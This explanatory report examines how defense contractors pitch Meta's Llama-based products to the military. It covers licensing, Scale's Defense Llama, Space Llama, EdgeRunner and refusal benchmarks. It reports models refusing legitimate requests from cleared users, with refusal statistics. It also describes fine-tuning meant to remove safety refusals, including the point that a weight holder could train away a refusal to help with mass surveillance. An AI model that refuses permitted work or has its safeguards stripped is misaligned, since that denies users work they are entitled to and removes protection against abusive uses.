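# How defense contractors pitch products built on Meta's Llama

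## What Llama is and how it became available to the US military

Llama is Meta's family of large language models, which are programs that read and write text. Anyone who accepts Meta's license can download a Llama model and run it. The license prohibited military use until November 4, 2024, when Meta made an exception for US government agencies and their contractors. Several defense contractors have since offered products built on Llama to the military. Their main selling point is that the customer can hold its own copy of the model.

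### What it means to hold the weights

A language model takes in a sequence of words, predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers it learned in training. A fairly small Llama model has 13 billion of them. To run a model, a user needs its weights, some code and a computer with enough memory. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the smaller Llama models typically run on the kind of chip found in phones and PCs, while the larger ones need several specialized processors to respond quickly.

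The maker of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. Users send each request over a network to servers run by the maker or a cloud company, and the maker can change the model or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, users copy the weights once and can then run the model entirely on their own machines. Meta says in its FAQ that it cannot see what people type into a downloaded Llama or what comes out. The NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, pointed out that open weights also make misuse harder to monitor.

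Having the weights also lets a developer fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples to change its knowledge, tone or behavior. One common method, low-rank adaptation, can keep the cost down by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional numbers. Some makers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but only on their own servers and under their own rules.

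The contractors' material constantly uses four terms for where a model runs. On-premises means on computers that the user's organization controls. A classified network is a government network for secret data, separate from the public internet. The Department of Defense, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War, relies mainly on SIPR, for data up to the secret level, and JWICS, which it describes as a top secret network originally designed for intelligence agencies. A disconnected setting has no reliable link to any outside network, such as a submarine, a spacecraft or a forward position. Edge computing means processing data on small machines where the data originates, not in a data center.

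A classified network can have large data centers behind it, and a cloud company can install a closed model there if the government approves. A submarine out of contact cannot reach a server. The war in Ukraine has made the problem of lost connections more pressing. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how jamming cuts units off and how their radio signals give away their position, so even a working connection can be dangerous.

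### The ban and the exception

Having Llama's weights does not by itself give someone the right to use them. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* makes the acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses, a binding part of the agreement. Under Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model for activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, and the first entry on the list reads "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The same entry covers anything subject to ITAR, the US rules on arms exports. A contractor could argue that the ban doesn't cover a tool that summarizes repair manuals for a transport plane, since the tool is military but hardly dangerous in itself. But much of what defense contractors make falls under ITAR, and few of their lawyers would have wanted to rest a product on that argument.

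According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024), Meta's approval of November 4 covered more than a dozen agencies and contractors. Meta's president of global affairs at the time, Nick Clegg, in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named fourteen partner companies. Some, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, mainly host the model on secure clouds. Four matter most here because of what they have built:

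- Scale AI, which prepares training data and sells AI to the military, offers Defense Llama, a version fine-tuned for national security work.
- Booz Allen, a consulting firm, offers Space Llama, which it built for the International Space Station.
- Lockheed Martin, the arms maker, has put Llama into its AI Factory, a set of internal tools, for uses such as writing code and analyzing data.
- Oracle, the database and cloud company, uses Llama to pull together aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians can find faults faster.

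Meyer (2024) pointed out in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that Meta was already an investor in one of these businesses, Scale AI.

The Deccan Herald called the move an exception to the policy, which is accurate because the ban stayed in place. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2025, still forbids military, warfare and espionage uses. It also has a clause, absent from the Llama 3 policy, against circumventing or removing safety measures. Safety training makes a model refuse certain requests, and a contractor who wants to train away those refusals would seem to need Meta's permission for that as well. Clegg's announcement does not set out the terms of the exception, how long it lasts or whether Meta can withdraw it.

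A Meta spokesperson said in November 2024 that the company would also share Llama with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). On September 23, 2025, Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the European Union (Galvin, 2025). In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Clegg's successor, Joel Kaplan (2025), pitched Llama to governments, saying they could download it without passing sensitive data through an outside AI provider, fine-tune it on their own secret data, host it at various levels of classification and run it on devices in the field. His only example of the US military using Llama was a pilot project with an Army support command to speed up routine repairs.

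The European part of the extension is hard to reconcile with the public license. The Llama 4 terms bar companies based in the EU from using the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, but the restriction doesn't apply to end users of products that contain them. Unless Meta has also waived this restriction, a French contractor could not build an image-reading product on Llama 4, though a French ministry could buy one from an American contractor.

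### Why "open source" is a disputed label

Clegg used the phrase "open source" thirteen times in his post, by Meyer's count. Meta uses the phrase to mean that it gives away the model and its weights. The Open Source Initiative has objected to this usage since Llama 2. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It repeated the charge for the next generation of Llama in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, saying that the license does not let people use the model for whatever purpose they choose, discriminates among users, and restricts fields of activity.

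Another objection, separate from the license, is that Meta does not disclose Llama's training data. Shortly before the November announcement, the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which requires the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists Llama 2 among the systems that fell short. In its own FAQ, Meta answers the question of whether Llama is open source by calling its terms a "bespoke commercial license".

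"Open-weight" is a more exact term for Llama than "open source", since it means only that people can download, run and alter the weights, subject to the license. Without the training data, a military customer cannot fully check what Llama learned from or rebuild the model from scratch. Contractors needed an exception because the license restricts how Llama can be used. A license that met the Open Source Initiative's standard would have let both the Pentagon and China's army use Llama from the first day.

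### The Chinese adaptation

Researchers linked to China's army had already adapted Llama for military use without the right to do so. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), published by Reuters on November 1, 2024, three days before Meta's announcement, described a model named ChatBIT. Six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body, had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama on 100,000 military dialogue records so that it could process intelligence and answer questions useful for operational decisions. Accounts differ on whether they started from the first Llama or from Llama 2.

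It is hard to tell how good ChatBIT was. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) explains that ChatBIT's makers compared it with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot also based on Llama, using BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a text matches a reference answer. ChatBIT scored higher, and it correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna did not. But a model trained on military dialogue should beat a related model without that training on military questions, so the result is little evidence that ChatBIT could compete with better models. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean". The researchers did not specify whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

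Meta replied that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorized. It also called the role of a "single, and outdated" version of Llama irrelevant, saying that China was investing more than a trillion dollars in the AI race and that Chinese companies were releasing their own open models at least as fast as American ones. The point about Chinese models is fair, but "single" is harder to defend because Cheung found several other cases. Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, and their method raised the jamming strategy's score by about 25 to 31 percent in a simulation. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops.

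Cheung calls the license restrictions "paper tigers", and on this evidence they were, at least for users beyond the reach of American courts. Meta cannot see what happens on someone else's computer, and by August 2024 people had downloaded its models more than 350 million times. The ban did constrain American contractors, who have lawyers and government contracts to lose. In November 2024, those contractors gained permission to use a technology that was already available to their rivals. Any advantage over a Chinese laboratory with the same weights has to come from the data, engineering and access to military networks that the contractors add.

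Meyer doubted that the announcement was a response to the ChatBIT story, because nobody assembles that many partnerships in a few days. But Meta executives already feared harsh regulation of open models, the Deccan Herald reported, and the story sharpened that worry. After Reuters published it, Michael McCaul, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for export controls on American AI. Meta responded by presenting openness as the patriotic choice. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that America must embrace open innovation "or risk ceding its AI lead to China". Clegg argued that one open standard for AI models would probably spread around the world, as Linux and Android had, whether or not the United States took part, and that it should be American. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, returned to this theme in August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, after the company had changed course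 more than once.

### The sales case

Contractors are less concerned than Meta with world standards. They have to persuade military customers to choose Llama over closed models, which were also available by late 2024. Hays (2024), in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had also become open to military work, and that Microsoft had won approval for defense agencies to use OpenAI's models with less sensitive information. Most of the military's projects with such models were still small trials. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) later endorsed part of the argument for open weights, noting that many governments have data they cannot send to the seller of a closed model and that startups can use open models without depending on such a seller.

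Taken together, the contractors' and Meta's arguments come down to three claims:

1. The model can be customized. Whoever holds the weights can retrain Llama on military material and change which questions it will answer. For a buyer, the test is whether the retrained model does military work better than a good general one.
2. It runs on machines the user controls, including machines with no connection. This covers on-premises computers, classified networks, disconnected settings and the edge, and the advantage over closed models need not be the same in each.
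3. It frees the user from dependence on a vendor. A copy of the weights keeps working if its maker raises prices, changes its policy or abandons the product, though the maker's license still applies and nobody else is obliged to supply a successor.

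## Customization: Scale AI's Defense Llama

Scale AI announced Defense Llama on November 4, 2024, the day Meta opened Llama to defense contractors. It is the best-known test of the claim that anyone with Llama's weights can make it better at military work. The announcement, *Defense Llama* (2024), describes a version of Llama 3 for planning military or intelligence operations and finding an adversary's weak points. For example, a planner might ask it how an enemy would attack an American base, and then how to counter the attack.

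Some people in the military already had access. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, Dan Tadross, then Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, said the users included people in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations. He would not name the units or their networks. The public license had banned military use until that day, so either Meta had privately given Scale permission or Scale had started without it. Permission is more likely, because the announcement credits a collaboration with Meta.

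### Refusals on secure networks

Tadross told DefenseScoop that it made sense to stop a public chatbot from discussing warfare, drug use or human trafficking. But the models kept refusing requests on classified networks, where all the users were trained and approved officials. Refusals come mostly from a model's weights, which stay the same when they are moved to a secure network.

Tadross described an officer who asks a model for help during an exercise and is told to seek a diplomatic solution. "You slam the laptop closed," Tadross said. He also disliked the models' tone, because an answer that reads like a social media post does not inspire much confidence. The product grew partly out of Scale's trials with combatant commands and the Marine Corps University's School of Advanced Warfighting.

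### Two training steps

Scale used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on questions paired with answers that the trainers consider good. For each pair, a program slightly adjusts the model's weights to make each word of the answer more likely. After many examples, the model tends to answer similar questions in a similar way. Scale's dataset, which the company calls "vast" without giving a size, included military doctrine, international humanitarian law, and policies meant to match the Defense Department's rules on armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. Such examples can teach a model facts, and if they answer questions that the original model would have declined, they also make it less likely to decline.

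The other step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's opinions of the model's answers. In the usual version, raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and further training moves the first model toward answers that should rate well. Tadross described a simpler version in which trainers looked at a response and supplied the one they would have preferred. Scale used this step for tone, building many examples from the intelligence agencies' existing style guides. In its announcement, Scale promises the style of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies.

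A house style helps analysts whose reports have to match everyone else's. It can also hide mistakes, because an error looks more trustworthy in the sober prose of an intelligence report than in chatty prose. Raters judging tone may not notice that a fact is wrong.

### The demonstration

Tadross showed DefenseScoop the result in Donovan, Scale's platform for government users, with Defense Llama next to another commercial model. His first prompt asked which munition a planner should choose to destroy a hardened structure while limiting the damage to a nearby civilian facility. Defense Llama gave a long answer that listed considerations such as the hardness of the target, its distance from civilian facilities, the surroundings and the time available. The other model returned an apology that called the question outside its scope and suggested looking elsewhere.

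The second prompt asked what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. Defense Llama wrote several paragraphs about ballistic missiles, cyber warfare, intelligence gathering, terrorist groups and naval forces, while the other model refused to answer.

This supports Tadross's complaint, at least for one model. A history student might ask the Iran question, and refusing it protects nobody. But Scale chose both prompts, and DefenseScoop's report does not name the other model, so nobody can repeat the comparison or check whether that model was unusually cautious. The Chinese researchers behind ChatBIT, by contrast, named the model they beat. Plain Llama 3 would have been a more useful comparison, because any difference between it and Defense Llama would have come from Scale's training. Only Tadross vouched for the accuracy of the Iran answer.

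### The advertised airstrike

Scale's website included a similar example, which The Intercept showed to experts. In the image, a user asks which JDAMs (kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones) an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building with little collateral damage. Defense Llama suggests three bombs, ranging from 500 to 2,000 pounds.

Trevor Ball, a former explosive ordnance disposal technician in the US Army, said the answer mislabeled the warhead on two of the bombs and included a 500-pound penetrating bomb, which the United States does not have. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, the director of Armament Research Services, said it confused features of different bombs and was "generic to the point of uselessness to almost any user". Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer who had helped plan strikes on the Islamic State, said it "completely fails" to pick the right weapon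 while minimizing civilian deaths.

They also objected to the question. Ball pointed out that by insisting on a JDAM and on destroying the building, the user had already ruled out the munitions that planners generally use to limit collateral damage. The user also said only that the building was concrete. Jenzen-Jones wanted to know where it was and why the aircraft had to be an F-35. A competent colleague would have asked these questions before recommending a bomb. Bryant said that a team of experts normally makes these decisions together, and that the munition is only one factor in protecting civilians. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches law at Utrecht University, thought that consulting the chatbot in this way would sidestep military planners' legal obligations.

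Scale's spokesperson, Heather Horniak, replied that the image was meant only to show that a customized model "can respond to military-focused questions". She called it "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical example on a website as the output of a deployed model. After The Intercept asked for comment, Scale added the caption "for demo purposes only" to the image.

Horniak had a point, since the experts were judging an advertisement, and in the live demonstration Defense Llama did mention the kind of selection criteria that Jenzen-Jones found missing. But Scale picked this example to sell a model it describes as accurate, and published it with the errors. Horniak also defended much less than the announcement promised, since a model can respond to a question and get the answer wrong. A planner who gets a refusal at least knows to ask someone else. Jenzen-Jones thought the advertised answer would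 be most dangerous to an analyst without munitions training, who would be less likely to question its technical data.

### Scale's unpublished scores

Scale could answer much of this criticism with test results. Its product page, Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, mentions testing with "the first Scale-created Department of Defense-specific evaluation benchmarks". Strictly read, "first Scale-created" means only that Scale had not made such benchmarks before. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, and these are supposed to ensure that the model understands military subjects and government terminology. The page gives no scores, sample questions or comparison with plain Llama 3, and no scores for Defense Llama appear to be public elsewhere.

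They may have grown out of an earlier project. Scale announced on Business Wire in February 2024 that it would develop tests for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, covering uses such as organizing the findings of after-action reports. Scale was therefore helping the department decide how to grade language models while preparing to sell it one. This gives outsiders more reason to want the scores, though it is not improper in itself.

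Some secrecy is reasonable because published questions could reveal what the military cares about and end up in the training data of later models. Publishing only the scores would reveal much less. The Army published results for its own fine-tuned open models a month before Defense Llama appeared. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) covers three versions of a model called TRACLM and compares it with other open models on MilBench, a set of Army tests.

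Scale is more open about other subjects. In February 2025, Scale AI and CSIS introduced a benchmark that tests how models handle foreign policy crises. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, has measured how often models refuse to help people defend computer networks. Models refused outright in 12.2 percent of conversations, and in 43.8 percent when the task was system hardening, which means making a computer harder to break into.

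The shortage of evidence extends well beyond Scale. Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan estimate in CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* that only about 2 percent of benchmarking studies concern defense, and most of those deal with cyberattacks and biosecurity. They write that AI companies cannot prove the real-world impact of their products "beyond marketing claims and demonstrations". They recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do the same task with and without AI. An uplift study of Defense Llama could have one group of planners use it, a second use a general model and a third work unaided, with experts grading the plans without knowing which group produced them. Scale has published no such study, and buyers have not insisted on one. The company still won a $500 million Pentagon contract in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed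 Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026), though that deal was for data analysis and decision support more broadly.

### What others have measured

Other researchers have measured refusals and accuracy on military questions, though not with Defense Llama. Their refusal rates vary enormously with the questions.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. No model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions. Words such as "engage" or "hostile intent" sometimes seemed to trigger refusals, even when the question was about obeying the rules. Accuracy varied more than refusal rates. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scored highest, at 95.4 percent, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 88.7 percent.

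A larger model from the Llama 4 generation scored 94.3 percent. Some of its lead over Llama 3 must come from its size, and Scale does not say which size of Llama 3 it used. Still, the result shows a risk in customization, because a contractor can spend months training a model on military rules and then find that the next general model handles them about as well.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, found far more refusals. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military language models and so benefits if buyers worry about refusals. Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 realistic questions that they thought a model might treat as unsafe. The team tested 31 public models on these questions and used another model to classify the replies.

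| Model | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (highest) | 66.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano (lowest) | 1.5% |

These figures are consistent with the low refusal rates in the multiple-choice test, because Johns and colleagues screened their questions for violence, and choosing between three statements of a rule is a milder task than answering what the veterans asked. The veterans' questions were designed to be a worst case, so an officer using Llama 4 Scout should not expect it to refuse nearly half of ordinary requests. But the results show that the problem Tadross described is real and that Llama has it too, though less than most of the other models.

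Neither test gives a model credit for challenging a bad question. Johns and colleagues count any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, and FitzGerald and colleagues have a category for replies that are too generic or change the subject. The advertised airstrike answer would probably have counted as a success on a test of refusals, while an expert who replied that the question made no sense might have failed.

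The strongest published case for customization also comes from EdgeRunner. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared the fine-tuned model with GPT-5, then one of the best closed models, on four military tests at three levels of reasoning effort. The fine-tuned model won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven.

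That is impressive for a model that can run on a laptop, but the tests are private and belong to the vendor. EdgeRunner created three of them by adapting the process that had generated its training data, which may favor its model, and then had Army officers check the questions. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth from scratch, and every comparison on it was a tie. But that test has only 142 questions, so even a large difference can count as a tie. At the medium setting, the small model's error rate was 39 percent higher than GPT-5's, which was still within the margin of error.

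Even after all this military training, the fine-tuned model answered only 3.0 percent of the veterans' questions, the same as the original. A model can therefore learn about military subjects and still refuse to discuss them. When EdgeRunner later altered the model specifically to cut refusals, its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 percent at an answer rate of 69.5 percent, and by about 14 percent at an answer rate of 93 percent. Scale described different methods, so Defense Llama could have lost less accuracy or more. Scores from before and after its training would show which.

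### Whether customization needs open weights

Makers of closed models also produce military versions. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says that these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence and defense documents. Like Scale, Anthropic gives no figures.

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The contracts provide for "iterative refinement" of the companies' models for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, and they let the department share test data and brief the companies on its missions. A later amendment provides for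 OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands. So a buyer can have a closed model adapted by its own developers.

But the buyer has to negotiate over refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that one of the released documents, an updated OpenAI contract numbered P00003, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both parties signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

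OpenAI says it never agreed to those words. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, says the released text was an earlier draft by the department, which agreed to remove the wording after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon also calls the document a draft. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the text was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that confirmation because the department needed more time to look into it. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case.) The February 6 signature does not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about the wording of the final P00003.

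In both accounts, the department wanted fewer refusals and had to ask OpenAI for them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the company keeps control of its safety systems, provides its models only through the cloud and will not supply versions without guardrails. Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out using the models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions.

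Once Meta had lifted the license ban for contractors, Scale could decide which questions Defense Llama should answer and train it accordingly, without the consent for each change that OpenAI would require. Whoever holds a model's weights can fine-tune it on secret examples that never leave a classified network, retrain it when the mission changes, and test it before and after, without telling its maker what they changed. A negotiated version may well be the better model, but its maker has a say in which refusals remain. That is a nuisance to an officer asking about Iran's tactics, but a safeguard when the request is for help with mass surveillance, because a holder of the weights could train that refusal away too.

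The freedom to customize Defense Llama belongs mainly to Scale. The company offers the model only inside Donovan, and its announcement does not mention giving customers the weights. A military command that finds the model's answers too cautious, or finds that it recommends bombs too readily, may still have to ask Scale to change it.

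## Running on the user's own machines or with no connection: Lockheed Martin, Oracle and Booz Allen

Contractors also pitch Llama as able to run where closed models supposedly cannot, such as on a company's own servers, a secret network or a spacecraft with no link to the ground. The usual examples come from Lockheed Martin, Oracle and Booz Allen. The strength of each example depends on the machine, because a laptop in the field has far less room for a model than a data center does.

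### What fits on which machine

The main limit is memory. A computer has to keep a model's weights within quick reach because it uses them again for every word it writes. Llama's weights, or parameters, normally take 16 bits (2 bytes) each, so a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs about 140 GB, more than almost any laptop has. Quantization compresses a model by rounding each weight to a less precise number. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs about 35 GB.

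| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, smallest version | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Llama 3.2, smallest version that reads images | 11 billion | 22 GB | 5.5 GB |
| Llama 3, 70B version | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 218 GB | 54.5 GB |

The real requirements are somewhat higher, because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

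Dell's *No Cloud Required* describes a 70-billion-parameter model on a 128 GB machine that serves a rugged laptop in the field. The model must be compressed, because it would not fit at 16 bits per parameter. Edge0 (2026), which makes models for personal computers, reports running a 145-billion-parameter model on a laptop with peak memory use of 29 GB. That is 1.6 bits per parameter, so the software must either compress the weights much more or leave some of them on the disk. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) uses a much smaller model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on a 32 GB desktop without a graphics processor, in a simulation of drones and ground robots guarding a checkpoint.

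FitzGerald and colleagues also measured the speed of gpt-oss-20b, the OpenAI model that EdgeRunner fine-tuned, on two Apple laptops. A MacBook Pro produced 95 tokens (words or parts of words) per second and a MacBook Air produced 23, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet. Even the Air's output was faster than most people read. But the Air processed input at only 365 tokens per second, so a user who gave it 10,000 tokens of a repair manual would wait about 27 seconds for the answer to begin.

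Quantization reduces accuracy somewhat. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values before scaling, so the compressed model's predictions differ from the original's. The loss is usually modest at 4 bits and grows quickly below that, but it varies with the model and the task. A buyer should test the compressed version rather than rely on scores for the original. EdgeRunner tested its model with most of the weights compressed to about 4 bits, and it came close to GPT-5 on the company's own military tests.

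Switching to a much smaller model can reduce performance far more. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of military decision-making, tested two models with about 4 billion parameters each, Phi-3 Mini and Qwen3.5-4B. They scored 35.0 and 38.5 percent on one measure, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 75.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 percent. The small models almost never refused a request, which might at first appeal to an officer tired of refusals, but they also frequently authorized strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning their protected status.

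### Lockheed Martin and Oracle

Lockheed Martin (2024) announced on the day of Meta's exception that its engineers had built Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of data from across the company "securely and on premises". This is an advantage for an arms maker because many of its documents are secret or fall under export controls, and its staff cannot paste them into a public chatbot.

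Lockheed Martin said more than 40,000 of its US employees were "already using the capability". That figure seems to count users of the tool, which may have run on other models before Llama, so they may not all have used Llama. The uses the company listed are office and engineering work, done in buildings with reliable power and networks.

In 2025 Meta added an example from Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division. A team there used Llama to build a "virtual subject-matter expert" on the Joint Simulation Environment, a government system for flight simulation. The tool helped software engineers learn how the system works and write code compatible with it. Meta calls Llama "crucial" to this work but doesn't say how much time it saved or compare it with another model. Writing code for the simulator is a sensible task for trying out a language model, because incompatible code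 will often fail as soon as someone runs it.

The only public description of Oracle's aircraft maintenance tool appears to be one sentence by Meta. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* quotes it in full, including the promise of "getting critical aircraft back in service", and Fortune (2024) took its shorter version from Clegg's blog post. The sentence leaves out which aircraft the tool covers, whether any technician has used it and where the model runs. Oracle sells cloud computing, and a hangar at an air base usually has a network, so the tool may not run locally.

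### Space Llama

Booz Allen has published much more. Its Space Llama is meant to replace paper documents in the International Space Station's National Laboratory and to reduce the crew's reliance on instructions from the ground. Booz Allen (2025) describes these parts:

- a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 that reads both images and text;
- A2E2, short for AI for Edge Environments, Booz Allen's own software for running models on small, rugged computers;
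- Spaceborne Computer-2, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) assembled from its commercial server lines;
- Nvidia's CUDA software, which runs the calculations on graphics processors.

An astronaut asks Space Llama a question in plain English and gets a short answer with a list of primary sources. Booz Allen has not published a full account of how the system produces these answers, but it said an earlier version used retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, a program searches a stored collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the question, and the model writes an answer from them. Space Llama probably works in much the same way. Its model can also interpret the images in a manual, which its text-only predecessor could not.

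Booz Allen announced that predecessor in August 2024, after eight weeks of development. The team ran the experiment four times with new questions and got "repeatable responses", though these could still be wrong. It compared the occasion to the Wright brothers' first four flights. "If we can deploy generative AI in space, we can deploy it anywhere," said Dan Wald, who designed the system.

The Space Llama test took place on April 24, 2025, a day before the announcement. Reim reports in *Booz Allen, Meta Test 'Space Llama' AI System On Space Station* that the test verified the system as "fully functional" and at Technology Readiness Level 8. On NASA's nine-level scale, level 8 means that a finished system has passed its tests, and level 9 means that it has worked in real missions. Yet Booz Allen's technology chief, Bill Vass, called Space Llama a "proof of concept", a phrase NASA uses for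 level 3. The company also described the project as internal research and development, which suggests that no customer had ordered it.

Meta's announcement, reprinted in Pipeline's *Meta Llama Heads Into Orbit*, says the team cut the time for AI tasks "from minutes to just over a second", but does not identify the tasks or the system that took minutes. It credits Nvidia's software and libraries, so much of the gain may come from better use of graphics processors, which would speed up other models too.

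Booz Allen's boldest claims are about accuracy. The company says on its website that built-in safeguards guarantee Space Llama "will never hallucinate", or make things up. It also says that fine-tuning improved the model's trustworthiness by 30 percent and eliminated all false responses. It does not define trustworthiness, say how many questions the team asked or publish any of the answers. If trustworthiness means the share of correct answers, and Space Llama now gets everything right, a 30 percent improvement means it started at about 77 percent.

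No test of this kind could support the word "never". If the team had asked 100 representative questions and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Booz Allen also says that the model now summarizes documents, "rather than simply locating and displaying specific sentences verbatim". Summaries are easier to read, but they can leave out a step or merge two procedures, while a copied sentence at least matches the manual. The list of sources is a more convincing safeguard than the guarantee, if the astronaut has time to check it.

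Booz Allen also promises that Space Llama will not answer types of questions outside its purpose, which is a sensible limit for a repair assistant. Scale sells Defense Llama partly on the promise that it will answer questions rather than refuse them, so the two companies make opposite pitches about refusals for models from the same family.

The space station experiment shows that a useful kind of model can run on limited hardware without sending each question to Earth. Booz Allen says that its technology can also go to "remote battlefields", submarines and aircraft in flight, but it is arguing by analogy when it moves from the station to the battlefield. The station has a trained crew, known equipment and extensive manuals, while a unit under fire faces an enemy that moves, deceives sensors and may capture the computer, and last week's documents may already be wrong. Booz Allen has not published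 a test under such conditions.

There is little public information about what happened to Space Llama next. Booz Allen wrote that it wanted to reach level 9. HPE's timeline lists the April 2025 run and the February 2026 delivery of a newer computer for a Moon rover, but no further work with Space Llama.

### EdgeRunner and SOFChat

EdgeRunner looks like a closer match for the battlefield. Meta's 2025 examples include EdgeRunner's Llama-based model, which runs on consumer laptops and can help service members find a safe place to land an aircraft, translate languages or calculate food and water needs. Meta gives no test results for it.

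By October 2025, however, EdgeRunner was promoting the model it had built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In June 2026, the Polish technology site Spider's Web reported in *Wpuścili AI do tajnych danych armii. Ma działać nawet pod ostrzałem* that EdgeRunner's AI had gained access to secret US military data. Two months later, EdgeRunner and the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center announced EdgeRunner-Camo, a model for Army users that they trained partly on data from CamoGPT, the Army's own chatbot. Their announcement, published by Intelligence Community News as *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, claims up to 37 percent fewer errors on six new Army benchmarks. It does not name the underlying model or the model used for comparison, and leaves the details to a separate report. EdgeRunner's choice of gpt-oss suggests that a laptop product needs an open-weight model, but that it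 doesn't have to be Llama.

Meta's other military example is SOFChat, a system made by the startup Legion Intelligence for US Special Operations Command. Meta says SOFChat produces intelligence reports 18 times faster and processes video nine times faster. Legion Intelligence announced the same figures in July 2025 without saying how long the work had taken before or mentioning Llama.

Later figures do have baselines. *Governed AI Operations for National Security*, a page by Legion's reseller Carahsoft, says that intelligence summaries took Army analysts about four hours before Legion and five minutes with it, during an exercise on the secret network SIPR. At Special Operations Command, the time needed to process situation reports fell from eight hours to under one, and targeting officers produced intelligence summaries 94 percent faster. If "94 percent faster" means 94 percent less time,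 that is about 17 times as fast, close to the original claim of 18.

Even half those savings would matter to any headquarters. But the page gives no error rates and leaves unclear whether the five minutes include an analyst's check of the summary. Legion's software also works with both open and closed models, so readers cannot tell from the figures what Llama contributed.

### Classified and disconnected settings

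Contractors pitching local models conflate the need for secrecy with the need to work without a connection, but only a machine that may lose its connection needs the model on board or nearby.

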